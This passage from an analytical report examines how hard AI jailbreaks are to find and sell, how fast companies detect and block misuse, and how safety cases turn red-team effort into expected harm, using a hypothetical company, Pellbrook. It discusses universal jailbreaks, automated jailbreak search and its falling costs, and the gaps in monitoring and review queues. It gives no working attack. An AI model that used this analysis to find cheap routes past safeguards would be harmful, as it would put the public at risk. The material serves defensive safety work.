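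Relying on patches also assumes that attackers use a jailbreak soon after finding it. If they do, companies can discover and fix most jailbreaks while models are still relatively weak. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that a strategic attacker may do better to wait for a more capable model.

The essay models this as a choice of how many months, Δ, to wait. A jailbreak has a half-life of h months, so the chance that it still works halves every h months. The value of a working jailbreak grows by one unit each time model capabilities double, which takes τ months. If using it today is worth 1, the expected value of waiting is

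2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The best delay is h/ln 2 − τ, or zero if that is negative. For τ, the essay uses 4.3 months, the recent doubling time that the AI evaluation organisation METR found for the length of tasks models can complete. With a half-life of 12 months, the attacker should wait 13 months and can expect 1.9 times the value of attacking today. With a half-life of six months, the best delay is a little over four months and the gain is about 20%. With a half-life of three months, waiting gains almost nothing.

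Shortening the half-life to under three months would therefore remove the incentive to save jailbreaks, at least in this model. To do that, a company has to use its own red-teaming and general improvements to its classifiers to break jailbreaks that nobody has used against it yet, not just patch the ones used in attacks.

The model is deliberately simple. It leaves out attackers who need money this month and won't wait a year, and those who use a jailbreak quietly now and again later. Value might also grow faster or slower than the essay assumes. The essay compares jailbreaks with secret software exploits, which have a median life of about five years. But a five-year half-life would imply waiting nearly seven years, and few people would trust the model that far ahead.

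The essay gives no confirmed case of anyone saving jailbreaks, though its author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups do. It is probably safer to assume that attacks will appear early from opportunistic criminals, who already get results from old open models, than from state agencies. A company could measure the half-life of jailbreaks by asking its red team to withhold 20 working ones from the people who write patches and retry them every month. If ten still work after a year, the half-life is about 12 months. The withheld jailbreaks should be for less dangerous topics, because the experiment leaves known vulnerabilities unpatched.

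### Getting reports to the people who can fix them

A company may also learn of a jailbreak from an outside researcher, if the report reaches somebody. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that such reports often reach nobody. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A company could patch a jailbreak within an hour of reading a report and still leave it working for months if nobody read the report sooner.

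Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. To report jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, researchers had to be accepted into a programme and sign a confidentiality agreement at both companies. These agreements may stop a researcher from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is open to anyone, requires no such agreement, and lets researchers tell other affected companies.

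They call on companies to make four changes now:

- limit confidentiality agreements to dangerous details, and allow researchers to tell governments and other affected companies
- publish the criteria for judging how serious a jailbreak is
- accept reports all year, for every major kind of harm
- share data on jailbreaks and fixes with one another regularly

In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, alert every affected company at once and set a deadline before publication. It would also publish how long each model's developer takes to fix jailbreaks. Software security has had a similar body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988.

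Google has objected that a disclosure programme is the wrong solution because these problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Published repair times would help to settle the disagreement and let outsiders check assumptions like Pellbrook's, that a patch takes 14 days. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in more outside testing, but the unanswered email is a problem regardless. However, sharing reports more widely creates more places for a jailbreak to leak from before everyone has patched it.

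### Timing the response in drills

Companies can measure their reaction time with a drill. An authorised tester runs a harmful-looking project from an ordinary account, and the company records when the first harmful request arrives, when a monitor flags it, when a reviewer opens the case and when the service stops answering. The tester keeps sending requests until the block takes effect, because a decision to block the account may be recorded in a database before it reaches every product. The company should tell a few senior people about the drill so that nobody calls the police, but it shouldn't tell the reviewers.

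The testers then repeat the project 10 and 100 times faster. A single conversation can't go faster than the model writes, so they may have to run several at once. They also repeat the test at each speed with a backlog in the review queue. Flooding the live queue would delay real cases, so it is safer to simulate the backlog by delaying the drill's flag for as long as a real backlog would.

Suppose Pellbrook's test project needs 40 answers, and a person working by hand gets one every six hours. The monitor raises its first flag at the fifth answer. Reviewers close the account 20 hours later on a normal day and 70 hours later when the queue is under load.

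| Attack speed | Time needed for the other 35 answers | Answers obtained after the flag, normal queue | Answers obtained after the flag, loaded queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 210 hours | 3 | 11 |
| 10 times faster | 21 hours | 33 | 35 |
| 100 times faster | 2.1 hours | 35 | 35 |

Pellbrook reviews every flag within its promised three days in all six drills, yet the attacker finishes in three of them. In the drill at ten times the speed with a normal queue, the company blocks the attacker an hour before it would have finished, but by then the attacker has 38 of the 40 answers. Drill reports should therefore include the number of harmful answers delivered as well as whether the block came in time.

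An average response time can hide a dangerously slow response. If nine drills take two hours each and one on a Saturday night takes 60 hours, the average is under eight hours, but an attacker can choose to act on a Saturday night. Even 20 successful drills in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%, assuming each drill were an independent sample of ordinary conditions. Any response period in a safety argument, including the month in Clymer and colleagues' example safety case, needs to be supported by drill results.

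Real cases can supplement the drills. Anthropic used automated safeguards and human investigations to identify 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. For accounts like these, a company could calculate how long each one stayed open after its first flag and how much the attacker did in that time. These cases leave out attackers nobody caught, so drills are still necessary.

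The reporting channel should also be tested. Somebody outside the safety team can submit a harmless test jailbreak through the public form and time how long the report takes to reach an engineer who could fix the jailbreak.

### Blocking at once or reviewing later

When drills show that reviewers are too slow, the obvious remedy is to block flagged messages immediately. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 daily flags in the queue example are truly harmful, and that the 1,000 highest-scoring flags include 150 of them. Three policies then give these results after a week:

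| Policy | Wait for human review | Harmful messages answered a day | Harmless messages blocked a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block every flagged message | Not needed | 0 of 200 | 9,800 |
| Answer now, review every flag later | 28 days | 200 of 200 | 0 |
| Block the top 1,000, review the rest later | 24.5 days | 50 of 200 | 850 |

The mixed policy stops three-quarters of the harmful messages with less than a tenth of the false blocks. But it barely shortens the queue, so the other 50 harmful messages a day still go unread for more than three weeks. A second automated check could reduce both missed harmful messages and false blocks by holding back a reply for a few seconds while a better model reads the conversation. Testers should measure this check at peak traffic, when conversations may also have to queue for the better model.

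The zero in the second row covers only blocked messages. Reviewers also make mistakes, and someone wrongly banned loses a whole account instead of one answer. Immediate blocks can do the same damage if they apply to accounts. If a business's key is stolen, an automatic ban could shut down a service its customers depend on. Pausing only the suspicious requests and contacting the owner would do less harm, provided the AI company can tell the thief's requests from the owner's.

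When a monitor blocks requests immediately, attackers also learn which inputs failed. AISI's automated attack needed no other feedback. With delayed bans, attackers learn less about which request triggered the ban, but they still get the harmful answer, so delay makes sense only where one answer does little harm. Where a single answer could do serious harm, Pellbrook should block at once and count each block towards an automatic ban, so that attackers lose accounts as they gather feedback.

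## Recalculating the safety claim when costs change

Once Pellbrook has measured what an attack costs, tested its monitors and timed its reviewers, it has to decide whether the service is safe enough to keep running. It has to decide again whenever accounts, tokens or jailbreaks get cheaper. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough, can help with both decisions. Its writers break one broad claim into smaller, testable ones, so they can see which parts of the argument a price change affects.

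AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that red teams can measure how much effort an attack takes, but a company also needs to know how much effort is enough for a given level of risk. Clymer and colleagues propose one answer in their example safety case, in which an imaginary developer converts red-team hours into expected harm.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

The developer's main claim is that its AI assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, T, through one type of misuse. T could be a number of deaths or a sum of money per year. The case covers only novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it.

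Three smaller claims support the main one: that the assistant can't add serious risk in any other way, that the risk from novices stays below T while the developer maintains its safeguards and follows its policies, and that the developer will keep doing both. Measurements of attacker effort support the claim about novices.

To get those measurements, experts write harmful requests that represent the stages of the project. Red-teamers then try to get the protected assistant to answer them, in any order and wording. They may also buy black-market jailbreaks that a novice could afford. A grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from the assistant without safeguards). Each tester's results give a curve of requests completed against time spent evading safeguards.

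Poorly motivated testers would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. The developer therefore pays bonuses for success, replaces contractors who do much worse than their colleagues, and excludes people who own shares in the company. It also adds to each curve the penalty from the separate test of bans.

The patching schedule also needs adjusting for the test. The developer retrains its safeguards on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. A tester with a universal jailbreak could complete every request before the next update, but the example's experts judge that a novice can benefit from at most three answers a day. During testing, the developer therefore also patches after every three completed requests. This is reasonable if a novice needs each day's results to know what to ask next. But a novice who can predict the questions could collect all the answers on the first day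 and use them later. The adjustment would then make patching look more effective than it is.

The developer combines the curves into an estimate of how much time safeguards add to the whole project. The key equation is

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

where:

- r is the number of harmful requests the assistant has answered
- Q is the number of harmful requests a novice makes per day without safeguards, so r/Q is the number of days the project takes to reach r answers
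- E(r) is the total time, in days, that a novice spends evading safeguards to get those r answers
- p_pre(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after t days if the assistant has no safeguards
- p_post(t) is the same chance if the assistant has safeguards

In other words, a novice with r answers is equally likely to succeed with or without safeguards, but the safeguards delay them by E(r) days. Since E(r) varies between testers, the developer has to apply the equation to a range of values or choose a cautiously low one.

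Whether the delay prevents harm depends on how long attackers are willing to continue. Experts estimate this as a distribution, f(t), of the time that attackers spend before they stop. Expected harm per year is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The integral is the average chance of success across attackers who stop at different times. The developer calculates R using p_post, then subtracts the harm expected if the assistant didn't exist, which uses p_none, the chance of success without it. (The paper's formula for that baseline prints p_pre by mistake.) If the difference exceeds T, the developer doesn't release the assistant.

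### One project under three cost structures

Suppose a harmful project needs 60 answers and a novice uses three a day, so it takes 20 days without safeguards. Safeguards might add a day for every request, or ten days once while the novice finds a universal jailbreak that works on every request. If the novice buys a jailbreak instead, safeguards might add the half day it takes to get it working.

To estimate expected harm from these times, suppose that 32% of attackers would spend at least 20 days on the project, 20% at least 30 and 2% at least 80, with the share falling tenfold for every 50 extra days after day 20. Suppose also that an attacker with all 60 answers has a 5% chance of success, and one with fewer always fails. With 100 attempts a year and $20 million of damage per success, expected annual harm is $100 million multiplied by the share of attackers who collect all 60 answers.

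| Cost structure | Time spent on evasion, E(60) | Total time | Attackers who finish | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0 days | 20 days | 32% | $32 million |
| Bought jailbreak | 0.5 days | 20.5 days | 31% | $31 million |
| One-off search | 10 days | 30 days | 20% | $20 million |
| One day per request | 60 days | 80 days | 2% | $2 million |

Ten times as many attackers finish when they need a one-off search of ten days as when they need a day for each request. But a red team that reported only the time to its first harmful answer would give ten days for the one-off search and one day for the per-request work, which would make the weaker safeguard look stronger.

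Now suppose T is $5 million and the harm expected without the assistant is $0.2 million. The safety claim then holds only if at most 5.2% of attackers finish, which requires the project to take at least 59 days. The break-even point is therefore 39 days of evasion. Of the three structures, only the one that requires a day of evasion per request reaches it, and the claim fails if that time falls by more than about 35%, to below 0.65 days per request. If evasion time fell to a tenth of its current level, 24% of attackers would finish, and the safeguard would be weaker than the one-off search is now.

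### What the model takes for granted

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their model. They acknowledge that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them cautious by choosing suitable values.

| Assumption | About effort? | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks | Yes | Better tools shorten the whole project |
| 2. A fixed number of attempts happens each year, spread evenly | No | A published jailbreak attracts more attackers |
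| 3. Each attempt is independent | No | Attackers share jailbreaks or results |
| 4. The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | Yes | Attackers can pay money instead, or the assistant makes an attack more damaging |
| 5. Novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, but take longer | Yes | Attackers skip well-guarded requests or divide them into harmless pieces |
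| 6. Novices want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more | Yes | Attackers collect answers in advance, or use software that can process many at once |

The assumption that only time matters (number 4) is the hardest to reconcile with a bought jailbreak, because the equation can include the half-day needed to use it but not its price. Clymer and colleagues partly address this with a safeguard in which the developer buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever their price falls to something a novice might pay, then patches them. A company that did this would also learn what jailbreaks sell for. However, its purchases could increase demand for jailbreaks, and a seller may have more jailbreaks to sell.

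Effort affects the number of attempts (number 2), although that number isn't itself an assumption about effort. If an attack takes only a tenth as much effort as before, people who would never have started may decide to try. The model includes existing attackers who now finish but not these new ones, so a developer who reduces *E(r)* should also increase *a*.

Progress in AI could also raise Q, because agents can do some of the novice's work. If a novice could use 12 answers a day instead of three, 60 requests would take five days. The total would still be 65 days if evasion took a day per request. With a bought jailbreak, the total would be 5.5 days, which is too short to count as an attempt under the two-week definition. The developer would then need to revise the definition as well as the numbers.

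### Whether one month is fast enough

The developer in the example promises to keep testing after release and to correct a dangerous deployment within one month by improving its safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary, but they check it with a simulation.

In the simulation, novices begin attempts at random times. A universal jailbreak then appears and the safeguards stop working entirely. Attackers who are partway through keep their progress and continue as fast as they would without safeguards. For example, in the invented project where each request takes a day of evasion, an attacker has 30 answers after 40 days. If a universal jailbreak appears that day, they need only ten more days instead of 40.

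With the parameters Clymer and colleagues chose, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold, so a response within a month was fast enough. This result depends on three further assumptions. The first is that an assistant whose safeguards have failed behaves like one that never had any. The second is that a user's progress depends only on their current chance of success and the assistant they have, so someone who got halfway with safeguards is in the same position as someone who got halfway without them. The third is that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when they start, which is hard to believe if the jailbreak has been in the news.

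The three months also start when the jailbreak appears, but the developer's one month starts only when it identifies the growing risk. If the developer takes ten weeks to identify the risk, it has only about three weeks left. It should add the detection delay measured in its reaction drills to the one month before comparing the total with the simulation.

One month would be too long for the invented project, because a novice who started on the day the jailbreak appeared could finish in 20 days, and people already working on it would finish sooner. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They designed the case for projects that take weeks and many requests, leave faster threats as an open problem, and warn that the argument is hard to make where a few answers are enough to cause serious harm.

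### How fast attack costs are changing

Attackers who use AI to search for jailbreaks benefit from the same price cuts as everyone else. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 13-fold per year on average. It fell fastest just after AI first reached a score, at 75-fold per year, and slowed to 4.7-fold per year two years later. For example, the cost of answering a question on a PhD-level science exam at 75% accuracy fell from $0.30 to $0.0004 in under 18 months.

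Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that costs fell more slowly, by 5 to 10 times a year, between April 2024 and November 2025. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives the same range. It also reports that reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. The cost fell only threefold, because each token from the newer model was more expensive. An effort assumption stated in tokens would therefore have gone out of date much faster than the same assumption stated in dollars.

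The price of a particular model can also drop suddenly. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on 30 July 2026, about five weeks after announcing the model. Average prices fell more gradually. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the effective price businesses paid for tokens fell 41% between March and September. A company that updates its calculations once a year could miss a fivefold drop in the price of the model an attacker uses.

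Costs may rise instead for an attacker who needs the newest model. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best available models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models were larger and used more tokens to reason. A safety claim should therefore separate the fee for the target model from the cost of the attacker's own software, which can often run on an older or smaller model.

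These rates give a rough estimate of how long a safeguard that depends on AI fees will last. If an attack costs m times the attacker's budget and its price falls by a factor of g each year, it becomes affordable after log(m)/log(g) years. A $50,000 attack would fit a $5,000 budget after 11 months if prices fell 13-fold a year, and after 17 months if they fell fivefold. If the attack cost a hundred times the budget, it would take between 21 and 34 months to become affordable. Testing a safety claim against a tenfold price fall therefore shows roughly whether it will hold for the next year or so, and testing it against a hundredfold fall covers the next two or three years.

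The search is also getting more efficient. *AutoRISE* (2026), a paper on automated red-teaming, describes a program whose two runs cost about $116 in fees and took roughly 15 hours. It estimates that this is roughly 100 times cheaper than earlier approaches, and that trying the results on another model costs $1 to $3. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that automated attackers succeed more often when they have more computing power and can send more queries, so cheaper tokens can also raise their success rate. In the FAR.AI study, screening alone cut the estimated cost by a factor of 5 to 11.

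Automation saves human time as well as money. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 214,000 attack attempts, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. People who automate their attacks may also be more skilled, so automation might not explain the whole gap. The paper also cites a 70-challenge benchmark in which the best models were over 5,000 times more efficient than human operators on some difficult tasks. Such challenges are designed to be solvable, but the figure suggests that a hundredfold fall in human effort isn't an extreme case to test.

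Defenders can also make attacks take more effort. Davies attributes the longer jailbreak times in AISI's tests to engineering work, not to smarter models. General ability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues also attribute the strongest safeguards they tested to more than a year of work on several layers of defence. A company can't assume that its next model will be harder to attack just because it is more capable.

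### Changing several costs at once

A stress test shows how far costs can fall before a safety claim fails. Pellbrook's claim concerns a person with $5,000 and one month. As before, finding a universal jailbreak takes 20,000 tries, and each account costs $20 and closes after five flags. Suppose each try also costs 10 cents in fees, and Pellbrook has improved its classifier, so even its most careful tester triggers a flag on half of all tries.

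The search then costs $2,000 in fees and uses up 2,000 accounts worth $40,000, for a total of $42,000. Pellbrook first changes one cost at a time, then several together.

| Change | Cost of the search | More than the $5,000 budget? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $42,000 | Yes |
| Fees 10 times lower | $40,200 | Yes |
| Fees 100 times lower | $40,020 | Yes |
| Accounts 10 times cheaper | $6,000 | Yes |
| Accounts 100 times cheaper | $2,400 | No |
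| 10 times fewer tries | $4,200 | No |
| 100 times fewer tries | $420 | No |
| Fees and accounts both 10 times cheaper | $4,200 | No |
| Fees, accounts and tries all 10 times lower | $420 | No |

Pellbrook would miss an important weakness if it tested only one cost at a time. The claim still holds if either fees or account prices fall tenfold, but not if both do. This combination is realistic because a reseller can sell an attacker cheap accounts and discounted tokens together. Other combinations are also worth testing when one development could cause them. For instance, a published attack program could reduce both the number of tries needed and the skill needed to run them.

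Pellbrook should record a break-even value for each input to its cost estimate. With everything else unchanged, the claim fails if accounts cost less than $1.50, if the search takes fewer than about 2,400 tries, or if less than 3.75% of tries raise a flag. Fees have no break-even value, because the accounts alone cost $40,000, which is enough for the claim to hold. The values depend on one another, so Pellbrook has to recalculate all of them after any large change. For example, if fees fall tenfold, the break-even price of an account rises from $1.50 to $2.40.

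These values are more useful than a yes or no because somebody can monitor them. Pellbrook could check the price of its accounts every week and start repairs when it falls to $3, before it reaches the $1.50 that would refute the claim. On many platforms, phone-verified accounts already sell for well below $1.50, so a service with no other identity check would probably fail this test from the start.

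The company also has to decide beforehand what counts as failure. The table compares the attacker's budget with the full cost of 20,000 tries. That comparison is fair for a program that has to build up its attack gradually, but not for a search in which any try might succeed. At $2.10 a try, $5,000 buys about 2,400 tries. If each has an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of success, the attacker has an 11% chance of finding a jailbreak, even though the average search costs more than eight times the budget. To keep that chance below 1%, Pellbrook would need an account to cost at least about $249.

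Pellbrook could honestly describe the same result as "costs eight times the attacker's budget" or "works for one attacker in nine". If it chose the standard after seeing the results, it would be tempted to choose the more flattering one. Before anyone calculates the totals, it should write down the attacker's budget, the highest acceptable chance that an attack succeeds, the range for each cost and the combinations it will test. It should also write down what it will do if the claim fails, such as restricting the service until a repair passes the same test.

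The ranges also need supporting evidence. Price data provide good support for a tenfold fall in AI fees, and FAR.AI's results make a tenfold fall in search effort plausible. Evidence on account prices varies so much by country and platform that Pellbrook needs its own measurements. If the safety claim fails when all three costs fall tenfold, it relies on at least one of them staying high, and the company should be able to explain why it will. Failing this test doesn't mean the service is unsafe today, because nobody can show that all three costs will fall that far in the same year.

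### Whether raising the cost is enough

Supporters of effort-based safeguards argue that most would-be attackers are unskilled and that delay makes many of them give up. Delay also gives defenders more chances to notice the rest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes this as a race in which an attacker refused by one model will probably try others until they give up, attract attention or find a vulnerable one.

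The number of attackers who give up is probably the least certain number in the calculation. Clymer and colleagues take the distribution of attackers' time from expert surveys, and warn that their model's parameters are highly uncertain. Court records could show how long past attackers worked before they succeeded or quit. Account records could show how many banned users come back, but a company can't easily tell someone who gave up from someone who moved to a competitor.

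The jailbreak times that companies and governments publish are short compared with a project that takes weeks. In the invented example, evasion must take 39 days to keep harm within the limit, or about 310 hours at eight hours a day. AISI's experts needed just over seven hours to find their slowest published biology jailbreak. If an attacker only has to find a jailbreak once, a novice would have to take about 45 times as long as the experts for the safety claim to hold. That may be true of someone who has never attacked a model, but it would have to be measured. Supporters of the claim can fairly reply that a long search also produces flags, so the risk of being caught may deter people more than the time required.

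A few skilled attackers could also account for most of the harm. Suppose two well-funded groups join the 100 novices. Each group always finishes and has a 50% chance of causing $20 million of damage, so together they add $20 million of expected harm a year. Changing the effort required from ten days once to one day per request cuts the novices' expected harm from $20 million to $2 million, but the groups' stays at $20 million. Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting their claim to novices, though a company that does the same still needs a separate argument about everyone else.

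Critics also point out that attackers can choose the weakest model. FAR.AI's results support this, since the cost of finding a universal jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold between flagship models from major companies. Open models are even easier to misuse. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that they largely lack the safeguards that providers can add to hosted services, so attackers have little to evade. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that open models are a few months to a year behind the best closed ones. Even a perfect safeguard on a hosted model might therefore keep a given capability from attackers for less than a year.

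But the weakest model must be able to do the task. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues that weaker models comply with harmful requests but cannot complete hard tasks. In biology, where FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak, an attacker may also have fewer easy options than you would expect from the lowest overall figures.

Evidence on fraud is mixed. AISI found that open models with their restrictions removed gave noticeably more help than safety-trained ones, which supports the critics. But current text-based models gave only limited practical help with fraud overall, so attackers gained little by choosing the least restricted model. To settle the question for a particular type of harm, testers would have to let novices use any model they could access and measure how much of the task they completed.

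Earlier research found that jailbroken answers were less accurate, which would limit what an attacker gains by getting past a weak safeguard. Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable, and conclude that nobody should rely on it for safety.

Available weaker models create another problem for the safety case because each company subtracts the harm that would happen without its own assistant. Suppose two companies run equally vulnerable models. Each can argue that attackers would use the other one, so its own model adds almost no risk. Both calculations could be correct while the total risk stays high. Regulators or the companies would need to calculate the combined risk from all available models to see what harm better safeguards across the industry could prevent.

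The sale of ready-made attacks undermines effort-based safeguards most directly, because one skilled person can do the work for hundreds of customers. If searching for a jailbreak costs $10,000 and the seller finds 200 buyers, each needs to pay only $50 to cover it. How serious this is depends on the price of working jailbreaks and how long they keep working after the sale. A company could find out by making regular, lawful test purchases, as the developer in the example safety case does. If nothing on sale works, or a patch stops each purchased jailbreak within a day, the case for effort-based safeguards gets stronger.

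Most published tests measure how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole domain, but an attacker with a single project may need answers on only one topic. If a narrow jailbreak took two days to find, 29% of attackers in the invented example would finish, nearly as many as with no safeguards. The search could be harder for a novice, who may not be able to tell a correct answer from a plausible false one and could waste weeks on the false one. Red teams could measure both effects by giving some testers one narrow project, withholding the correct answers and timing them until experts confirm that the project is complete.

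Some protections don't depend on the attacker's costs. Clymer and colleagues point out that society can reduce the damage from a successful attack, or the chance that an attacker with full access to the assistant succeeds. For example, operators of power grids and hospitals can fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. In the invented project, halving D would cut expected harm from $31 million to $15.5 million even if every attacker had bought a working jailbreak.
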